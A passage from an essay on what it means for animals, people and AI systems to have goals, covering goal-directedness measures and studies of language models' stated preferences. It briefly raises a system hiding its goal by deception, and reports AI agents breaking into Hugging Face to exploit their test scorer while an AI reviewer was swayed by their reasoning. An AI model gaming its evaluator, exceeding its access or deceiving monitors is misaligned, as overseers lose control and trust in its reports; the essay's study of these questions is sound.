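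A rat that presses from habit gives no evidence that it is pursuing food. Pressing could itself be its goal, since a goal can be a way of acting, but only if the rat favours pressing rather than merely doing it. The rats that stopped pressing are more interesting for the philosophy of action. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of notes by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, observes that philosophers usually think an intention connects an action to the outcome it is directed to, and asks whether Dickinson's research suggests another connection. If it does, an animal could pursue food without forming anything as elaborate as an intention.

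### Obstacles and chess programs

Another way to find out what an agent is pursuing is to keep the reward the same and block the route to it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, based a criterion on this idea. He says an AI system wants an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. He makes no claim about what happens inside the system. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another MIRI researcher. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

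Alexander's robot does badly by this standard, since a projector or a lens is enough to defeat it. Soares also warns that a system can appear to have a particular goal until its circumstances change. Aliens watching early humans might have thought that humans were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but the invention of birth control would have shown otherwise. One reader doubted that attentive aliens would have been fooled, because people have probably tried to avoid pregnancy for as long as they have known what causes it.

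The criterion doesn't specify how varied the obstacles must be, and chess programs show why this matters. A good program wins almost however its opponent moves, and Soares counts this as a kind of wanting. *Chess bots do not have goals* (2026) disputes such claims. It points out that a trained program receives no reward for winning and does not know that the positions it is given come from a single game. The program does nothing if its opponent makes an illegal move, and it does not look for more games to win or lure weaker players into mistakes. The paper grants that among legal chess moves the program optimises winning, or something close to it. But it argues that many utility functions match "trying to win" on the board, and few of those still match it in the wider world. Since training rewards nothing outside the board, the paper sees no reason to expect the program to have one of those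 few.

A MIRI staff member replied that chess programs are safe because they can do so little, not because they have no goals. People can check a short list of possible outputs in advance, but not the outputs of a system that can do almost anything. The staff member added that MIRI had used chess programs, which pursue one end through a great many moves, as a counterexample to the claim that AI systems will never pursue an aim over a long time.

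The author answered that MIRI had never defined "goal", and offered two definitions. A system might be goal-oriented if a simple utility function explains what it does. By this definition, "trying to win" no longer explains a chess program's behaviour once we look beyond the board. Or a system might be goal-oriented if it moves towards some goal more than away from it. The author said that advanced AI will almost certainly have goals by the second definition, but that we should not infer from this what it will do in the long run.

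The two sides would make much the same predictions about any chess program. Both expect it to find the winning move, and neither expects it to stop someone from unplugging it. It easily passes Soares's test on the board, where every move by the opponent is a new obstacle, but fails it off the board. We can therefore say that it has the goal of reaching checkmate in the game it represents, as long as we don't infer that it cares about winning the way a person might.

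A person who wants to win at chess may not try to stop her opponent from leaving either. She could hide his coat, but she doesn't because she also wants to be polite. We can learn about her other goals from her restraint. The program's inaction shows only that it can't consider coats or power cables. Still, if the program searches through possible moves before choosing one, it at least compares alternatives, which Alexander's robot never does.

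### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued instead that we are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance. The alternatives are to predict a system's behaviour from the physics of its parts or from its design. We can predict when the woman's alarm clock will ring just by knowing how clocks work and what time she set it for. But it is much easier to predict where she will be at nine o'clock on Thursday from what she wants and what she believes about buses than from her physics or design.

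On this approach, we have good reason to ascribe a goal to a strong chess program while it is playing. Few people could trace its calculations, but anyone can predict that it will take an undefended queen if it has no better move. We have less reason to ascribe a goal to the blue-minimising robot. Its program is so short that we can predict everything it does from its design, including how it will respond to the hologram and the lens, which we would predict wrongly if we ascribed a goal to it.

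*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* warns against confusing Dennett's intentional stance with behaviourism. Behaviourists try to do without beliefs and desires, whereas Dennett ascribes them on the basis of behaviour and circumstances. The post adds that we will probably need to study a system's structure, because this may be the only practical way to find out how it would behave in situations where nobody has observed it.

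In the comments, someone objected that a system with a goal could temporarily behave in any way it was capable of, for example to deceive people. The author replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it, but wasn't sure anyone could detect the deception. The reply is correct, but it doesn't help an observer who has to decide what goal a system has before it acts on it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on systems to find mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable.

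### A score for goal-directedness

Attributing a goal to an agent can be more or less useful for predicting its behaviour, and we can measure how useful it is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They pick a candidate goal, work out how an agent with that goal would behave, and calculate how much better this predicts the actual agent's choices than assuming that it chooses at random.

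MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at the left end or the right end. The mouse notices which end the cheese is at, then goes left or right. The candidate utility function *U* gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that wanted the cheese might be good or bad at getting it, so they consider every level of success. For each level, they use the most random policy that achieves it, to assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. "Entropy" in the measure's name refers to this randomness.

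For a single decision, these policies make the chance of each option proportional to *e*^(β*U*). If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. As β increases, it takes the cheese more reliably, and if β is negative, it tends to avoid the cheese.

The score of an agent with policy π is then

MEG(π) = max over π′ of *E*[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π′ is any of the policies for the candidate goal. The sum runs over the agent's decisions. For each decision, *d* is what the agent does, *s* is what it knows at the time, and *n* is the number of options. *E* is the average over what happens when the agent follows π. We choose the π′ that predicts the agent best. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits.

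Suppose the mouse takes the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction sets β to about 1.1, which makes the odds of taking the cheese nine to one. The score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

A mouse that takes the cheese half the time scores 0, because nothing predicts it better than a coin.

| How often the mouse takes the cheese | Best β | Score in bits |
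|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 |

We can read the score as the strength of the evidence against random choice. If the mouse takes the cheese nine times in ten tries, that exact sequence of choices is about 40 times as likely under the goal-based prediction as under a coin flip. This matches the score, since ten tries at 0.53 bits each give 5.3 bits, and 2^5.3 is about 40.

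In the last row of the table, a mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since avoiding cheese so reliably is unlikely to be an accident. They mention that agents that do worse than chance could be given a negative score, which would separate the two mice. We still would not know whether the mouse that avoids the cheese dislikes it or, like the incompetent tea drinker, is perversely bad at getting what it wants.

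### What the score leaves out

A high score does not mean that an agent wants something badly. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a grid of 40 squares, where the task was to reach a corner without going over a cliff. A wind sometimes blew the agents towards the cliff. The more often an agent moved at random, the lower its score. But the score for reaching the target also fell when the researchers made the target larger, although the agents still behaved optimally. Many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. When nothing the agent does affects the outcome, the score is always 0, even if the agent wants that outcome, as a person walking outdoors wants air to breathe.

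We also can't use the score to distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect Y only through X, it scores at least as high for X as for Y, when we allow every utility function over each. Suppose the woman can affect whether the book is on the shelf next week only by handing it in today. She then scores at least as high for handing it in as for having it on the shelf, and we couldn't tell from watching her that she hands it in only to get it onto the shelf.

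If we score agents on their own actions and allow any utility function, everything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, including Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring agents on outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. But an agent may score low while pursuing a goal very effectively if they have not thought of the outcome it cares about.

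The score also applies only to the situation in which we measured it. In an ordinary room, the blue-minimising robot would score well for destroying blue objects, but with the lens on its camera, it would leave them alone. If we let it shoot only at the projector or the hologram, it would always choose the hologram and get the maximum score for keeping the room blue. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers could separate true goals from accidental ones by changing the situation and checking which goals still predict what the system does. Researchers can't calculate the score from a record of the agent's past behaviour alone, because they have to be able to try out various policies in its environment.

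### Agents and devices

MacDermott and colleagues compare an agent that has a goal with one that chooses at random, but most things without goals do not behave randomly. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had instead compared agents with devices in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by a rule that maps what it senses directly to what it does, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, Orseau's team assumed that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal and sometimes a random one, and gave simpler goals a higher prior probability. They then used the observed behaviour to calculate the probability that the system was an agent rather than a device.

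Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse turns right ten times in a row. MacDermott's measure gives the mouse the highest possible score for seeking cheese. But a device that always turns right would be certain to behave the same way. An agent that wants cheese but goes the wrong way one time in ten would turn right all ten times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If we thought the two equally likely beforehand, we should now think the mouse is nearly three times as likely to be the device as the agent.

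If we move the cheese to the left and the mouse turns left, we can rule out a device that always turns right, but not one that turns towards the smell. With only two directions, "it turns towards the smell" is about as simple a description as "it wants cheese", so we have little reason to prefer either. A large maze with dead ends would help, because an animal that always turned towards the smell would get stuck. A rule that listed the correct turn for every position would be very long, whereas the description "it wants cheese" would be as short as before. If the mouse still found the cheese, we would have good reason to call it an agent.

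This answer depends on how we measure simplicity and on the probabilities we start with. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right about simplicity and human quirks, a preference for short descriptions might give us reason to call the mouse an agent but not to call its owner one.

### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one of their examples, the mouse's grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MacDermott's measure gives this mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that no mouse could score higher there, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is not a serious problem if the score measures evidence, because we should not expect to find out whether a mouse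 wants cheese by watching it in a grid that has none.

They have a stronger objection about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another animal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. We can always add another condition to a description of what someone wants, and behaviour in any one setting will fit many of these descriptions.

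They also add a second mouse, so that each animal's best move may depend on what the other will do. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. In MacDermott's measure, the rest of the world does not respond strategically. Methods from game theory can deal with two mice, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The second mouse therefore makes goal-directedness hard to measure, but Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

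Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks can embody the same goal in too many different ways for anyone to identify it from those numbers. The experiment is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted data points into categories. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the program may have been unsuited to the job. They further argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse may have learned to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow.

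Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is about Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. On this view, two people with different purposes may each be justified in ascribing a different goal to the same system. A score based on this idea describes how well a system fits somebody's model of it, which is not a property of the system alone. They don't object to using such scores as rough guides, but they would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and study how behaviour that looks goal-directed develops there.

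A defender of the measure can accept much of this, because MacDermott and colleagues always measure an agent against a stated goal or set of goals. The score depends on which goals are tested, but it is not a matter of opinion. Once we have fixed the grid, the decisions and the candidate goal, a mouse that takes the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits whoever does the calculation. If two observers get different scores because they tested different goals, they are not contradicting each other.

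A relative score measures only how well the goals people thought of predict a system's behaviour, so this reply gives up some of what they hoped to learn, namely whether the system has goals at all. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the agent has none.

Experiments can at least narrow down the candidate goals. In the original grid, "wants cheese" and "wants something yellow" predict the same behaviour and get the same score. To separate them, we could put white cheese at one end and a yellow sponge at the other. If the mouse chose the sponge nine times out of ten, yellow things would score 0.53 bits and cheese would score −0.53, using the negative scores that MacDermott and colleagues suggested. We still wouldn't know whether the mouse wanted something yellow or something to chew.

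## What language models' choices show about their goals

Unlike a mouse, which can't tell us whether it wants cheese or just something yellow, a language model can answer thousands of questions about what it prefers. Researchers have looked for a ranking that fits these answers, much as economists look for one that fits a shopper's purchases. But a ranking alone does not show that a model has a goal, because a goal also has to guide what the model does.

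### A utility function from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state the model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". There were almost 125,000 possible pairs, so they concentrated on those they expected to be most informative. They also presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

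Models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average μ, with a variance σ². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which equals ½ at 0 and rises towards 1. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time.

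Utilities of this kind predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if each answer were a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. They tended to rank a state higher if it was likely to lead to something else they ranked high, as an agent with instrumental goals would. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities in the scenarios unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

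Some of the rankings were disturbing. To compare quantities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to a model's utilities for *N* lives in each country. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the curves implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. For example, if *a* were 1 for both countries and *b* were 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, one Japanese life and ten American lives would both have a utility of about 2.3, because ln 10 is about 2.3. But nobody observed GPT-4o making such a trade. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

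Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and may actively influence their decisions, but they acknowledge that they relied mainly on stated preferences. Unlike a shopper spending her money, a model that answers "A" neither receives what it chose nor gives anything up. A librarian could consistently rank 500 novels by how much most readers enjoy them without wanting to read any of them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the rankings of larger models resemble one another because the models learned from overlapping text. We would also expect this resemblance if the models had mainly learned how people tend to rank such things.

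### Answers that depend on the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much models' answers depend on the way researchers ask. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the presentation, by reversing the order of the possible answers or by asking for an answer's number instead of its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Someone who used only one version of the survey could easily mistake an effect of the presentation for a cultural value. Khan and colleagues also found unstable preferences when they asked models to judge job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone.

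When one case study let a model say that it was indifferent between two outcomes, the main findings taken from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. This objection to forced choices is more serious than the one about layout, because asking each question in both orders cancels out a habit of answering "A" but does not show whether the model would rather not choose. The woman buying soup has no favourite among the identical tins, but if she always took the nearest one, an observer who recorded only her choices might think she preferred it. Likewise, a model that is indifferent but chooses in some regular way will seem to have a preference. Forced choices also hide the fact that someone can't rank two options, such as a Fabergé egg and her wedding album.

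People's answers to surveys change with the wording of the questions, but some are still informative. The same may be true of a language model's answers. We can find out how informative they are by checking whether they predict anything else.

### Whether preferences predict what a model does

If a model's answers reveal a goal in the demanding sense, they should help predict what it does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using five leading models that they do not name. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and, separately, ranked 36 of them in a single list. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

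The researchers then gave the models other tasks in separate queries, with no mention of the models' own preferences. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to, all five models recommended the ones they had ranked higher, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. All five also refused more often to give this advice when the recipients were ones they had ranked low, though these correlations were weaker, from 0.57 to 0.83.

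The models' preferences had much less effect on how well they worked. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they favoured the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On harder tasks, in which the models used tools such as web search, the researchers found no effect, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

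The results on advice are the strongest but probably show the least about goals. Recommending a charity is very similar to saying you prefer it, and a model that had merely learned which charities people admire would do both. The refusals are more interesting, because nobody had asked the models to treat recipients differently. But a model may have learned to avoid controversial organisations, which could explain both their lower rank and the refusals. Slama and colleagues say they found correlations, not causes, and that learned associations probably explain their results better than the deliberate pursuit of a preference. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the study does not show what the models would do after thinking at length.

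The models' stated reasons for refusing were not always reliable. On the reading questions, some models said that answering would be cheating, but their pattern of refusals suggested that the real reason was the recipient. People also give plausible but mistaken reasons for their choices.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder. They fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then had the models write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, telling them in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. For each task, a model wrote one text for an outcome it ranked near the top and another for an outcome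 it ranked near the bottom. A panel of three AI judges compared the two texts without being told which outcome each was for.

Across 8,400 such comparisons, texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Other changes to the prompt showed that the judges could detect better work when the work did improve.

| One prompt | The other prompt | How often the first prompt's text won |
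|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays did not help either. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices do not identify "desires" that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. They did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

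Adams and Dickinson's rats worked less for a food once they disliked it, but the models' writing stayed the same when the outcome changed. However, the rats had learned from experience that pressing the lever brought food, while the models had only a sentence about a sponsor. A model that did not believe that sentence would have no reason to write better, however much it cared about the outcome. The result for harmful outcomes counts somewhat against this explanation, because it shows that the models reacted to what the sponsor would fund. But they may have learned in training to respond badly to any mention of harm.

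*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a mismatch, in several games. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers and used those preferences to predict the models' choices in each game's last round, when a player has no later rounds to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual choices most consistently in how much money the model itself would receive. For the partner's money and the environment, the differences depended on the game and the model.

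These studies suggest that a model's stated preferences are good evidence of what it will recommend but poor evidence of what it will work for. They do not count against the minimal claim, which requires only a thin goal. A model that translates a passage well because a user told it to do its best may have the goal of doing as the user asked, regardless of what the sponsor plans to fund. The exhortations had by far the largest effect in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, so studying how a model pursues the tasks people give it might teach us more about what guides it.

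### Lack of ability and lack of effort

A model that does a task badly may be making little effort, or it may be trying hard and lack the skill. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Their measure is

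GD = (*E*[*R*] − *E*[*R*₀]) / (*E*[*R*ᶜ] − *E*[*R*₀]).

*E*[*R*] is the model's average result on the task, and *E*[*R*₀] is the average result of acting at random. *E*[*R*ᶜ] is the best average result achievable with the model's abilities. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

Suppose we ask a model to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so picking blocks at random gives an average of 16. The model has to measure the blocks with an unreliable ruler, but it can measure each one any number of times. When its only task is to estimate heights, it is accurate enough that we would expect it to find the best pair 80% of the time and the second-best pair otherwise, for an average of 17.6. If its towers actually average 16.8, it could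 have done better by trying harder, and its score is (16.8 − 16) / (17.6 − 16), or 0.5. A second model's towers also average 16.8, but it is so bad at estimating heights that we would expect no more of it, so it scores 1.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks like this in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random errors and irrelevant text interrupted them. To estimate a model's capability, the researchers tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

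Most of the models fell short of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still fell short of its abilities.

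The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. When the researchers made a tower of blocks collapse and watched whether the model would rebuild it, the order was again similar, except among the Gemini models. This consistency suggests that the score measures something about the model, not just one task. But the method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model were equally careless on both, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score.

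Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursued the goal in the prompt, so a low score does not show that the model has few goals. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Similarly, a person may stack blocks carelessly because she has another goal, such as going home.

### What researchers can learn from a model's internal states

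A model may also fail because it has misread its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid, moving one step at a time, and was shown the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls, but it did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid or swapped the start with the goal. A system that had only memorised a list of moves would have failed on these altered grids.

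In some grids the model first had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key on 17% of its trips, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its detours may be closer to a habit than to the pursuit of a second goal of collecting keys.

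The researchers then trained probes, small programs that predict particular information from a network's internal activity. A probe correctly identified the contents of roughly 70% to 75% of the squares from GPT-OSS-20B's activity before the model began to reason about its next move. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers treated this reconstruction as the model's own map and worked out which moves would be best if the map were correct.

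On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were among the best moves on the reconstructed map. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the goal but mistaken about its own position. Wei Dai's imaginary robot made the same kind of mistake about the hologram. A probe might detect that mistake even though watching the robot would not reveal it.

The figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from false beliefs. There are only four possible moves, so a careless move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. Of all the model's moves, about 87% were best on the real grid and 82.5% were best on the reconstructed map, so the map predicted the model's moves less well. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because the model represents positions imprecisely, whereas they had to choose a single square for each.

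The same paper also tests whether the model's moves can be predicted from its internal activity. After the model had reasoned but before it moved, a probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, another probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about several steps ahead, but no one has been able to read a complete plan from it.

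A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where their probes had read the map had no effect. The probes therefore offer a reasonable explanation for some of the model's mistakes, but only weak evidence that the map guided its moves.

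*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum post, describes a probe that researchers used to look for preferences in the internal activity of Google's Gemma-3-27B as it read one task at a time. When they later offered the model pairs of tasks, the probe's readings predicted which task it would choose 77% of the time. So the activity reflects something related to the choice even when the model is reading only one task. The activity might reflect a liking for the task, or a feature such as how easy or harmless the task is. To find out whether the activity guides the model, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model behaved differently.

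In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research nonprofit METR examined the actions and recorded reasoning of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents did so as part of an effort to learn how to exploit the system scoring them on a test. The investigators relied heavily on an AI model to read the records. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist said this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning.

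## Whether an agent could have no goals

The language models that wrote equally well whatever a sponsor planned to fund may have been pursuing only the task in front of them. Some people would say that such a system has no goals, just as the woman with the library book said she had none. But people use these words for at least four different conditions:

- An agent may favour nothing at all.
- It may have goals that it doesn't know about.
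- Its goals may all be brief, or may keep changing.
- It may take its goals from someone else.

An agent lacks goals in the thin sense only if it favours nothing. Deliberate action is compatible with the other three conditions, so the minimal claim would be false only if something could deliberate while favouring nothing.

### Deliberating when nothing counts as better

Suppose the woman wakes up one morning favouring nothing. She still knows that it will rain and that wet books warp, and she can work out what will happen if she takes or leaves the umbrella. But these predictions give her no reason to choose either option, because to her a warped book is no worse than a flat one.

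She can't solve this by picking, as she did with the tins, because she at least wanted soup when she chose between them. Now she doesn't care whether she takes the umbrella, stands in the hall until evening, or ever decides. She could toss a coin, but she would have no reason to toss it or to act on the result.

She would also have no reason to start deliberating. People compare their options because they want to choose well, or at least to get the choice over with. If she had thoughts about the rain anyway, they would be involuntary, like a tune stuck in her head.

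An agent without goals could still behave in any way, though contributors to web forums sometimes say, mistakenly, that it would do nothing. The woman's hand might go to the umbrella from habit, and the twitching robot moves all day without wanting to. But an agent that favours nothing would have no reason for what it did, and premise 1 requires a reason.

A critic may object that our argument succeeds only because of how we define deliberate action. If an action counted as deliberate whenever it followed a calculation about consequences, a program could deliberate without favouring any outcome. For example, it could predict the results of ten possible moves and then choose one at random. But it would choose the same way without the predictions, so it is odd to say that it chose by deliberating.

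### Knowledge that makes no difference

Shah has described a similar case, an agent that understands the world but whose knowledge doesn't affect what it does. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), he writes more generally that even an intelligent agent could act "with no goal in mind simply because it was programmed to do so".

If intelligence means understanding, Shah's agent is intelligent, but we could not discover this by talking to it. Answering a question is an action, so its answers would be no better than if it knew nothing. We would have to look inside it, as researchers did when they used probes to find a language model's map of a grid.

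However, the agent does not act deliberately. Suppose it knows that it will rain and picks up an umbrella. It would have done the same if it had expected sunshine, so the rain was not its reason, and nothing else it knows could be its reason either. An agent can also lack goals without being indifferent. This one might prefer dry books to wet ones, but that preference wouldn't guide its behaviour, so under premise 3, keeping books dry would not be one of its goals.

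A small change would give such a system a goal. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested that the standard example of AI without goal-directed behaviour is a program that searches for proofs or disproofs of statements from a database. Shah agreed, but pointed out that someone could use the program to act by querying it for the action that would lead to the highest value of some function. The resulting behaviour would be goal-directed. The program would contain no new information about the world, but the information it had would now help to rank actions.

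Shah thinks that very intelligent AI systems will probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically useful. This prediction is about what people will build rather than about intelligence itself.

### Sceptics who suspend judgement about what is good

Ancient philosophers had a similar dispute about people. The sceptics suspended judgement about how things really are, including whether anything is good or bad. Their opponents objected that nobody could live like this. The Stoics, for example, held that a person acts only after assenting to the impression that something is worth doing, so a consistent sceptic, who would withhold that assent, would never act.

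In *Against Colotes*, Plutarch discusses a version of the objection from Colotes, a follower of Epicurus, who asked why someone who suspends judgement walks to the door and not into the wall when he wants to go to the market. Plutarch answers that the door appears to him to be a door and the wall does not. This explains how the sceptic can find his way out without firm beliefs, but Colotes had already assumed that the sceptic wants to go to the market.

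Sextus Empiricus, a physician and sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, gave a fuller reply in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. He admitted that sceptics can't be completely inactive, but said they follow appearances without holding opinions about what lies behind them. They are naturally able to perceive and think. Hunger leads them to food and thirst to drink, so they can eat without any view on whether eating is good. They also go along with the laws and customs of their community and practise the skills they have learned.

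But a sceptic who goes to the kitchen because she is hungry does favour eating, since an urge is a pro-attitude. Her case is consistent with the minimal claim, though it is a problem for philosophers who think that everyone who acts must believe something to be good.

In *Against the Ethicists*, Sextus considers a sceptic whom a tyrant orders to do something unspeakable. Sextus's critics say that the sceptic will either refuse and accept death or obey to avoid torture, and in both cases he will have chosen one thing and avoided another. Sextus accepts this, and says that the sceptic will choose according to the laws and customs he grew up with, and will bear the suffering more easily than someone who also believes that it is bad by nature. So Sextus allows that sceptics have preferences, and denies only that they get them from philosophical theory.

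Sextus Empiricus says that sceptics aim to be tranquil in matters of opinion and to have moderate feelings about what they can't avoid. He compares them to the painter Apelles, who tried to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, gave up, and threw his sponge at the picture. The sponge left the mark he had wanted. Sceptics similarly hoped to become tranquil by finding out which appearances were true. When they failed, they suspended judgement, and tranquillity followed as if by chance.

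Modern scholars disagree about how much a sceptic can believe. Myles Burnyeat argued that nobody could live with as little belief as Sextus recommends, while Michael Frede thought sceptics could keep many ordinary beliefs. On either interpretation, a sceptic who acts for a reason has a goal.

### Acting without desire in the *Bhagavad Gita*

Sextus asks his readers to give up opinions about what is good, but the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Sanskrit poem, seems to ask its readers to give up desire itself. Just before a battle, the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight because he has relatives and teachers on the other side. The god Krishna tells him to do his duty without attachment to the results and to treat victory and defeat alike. Commentators call this ideal *niṣkāma karma*, or desireless action.

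If every action comes from a desire, Krishna is asking for something impossible. This worry dates back at least to the *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Indian legal text, which says that nobody is ever seen to do anything without desire.

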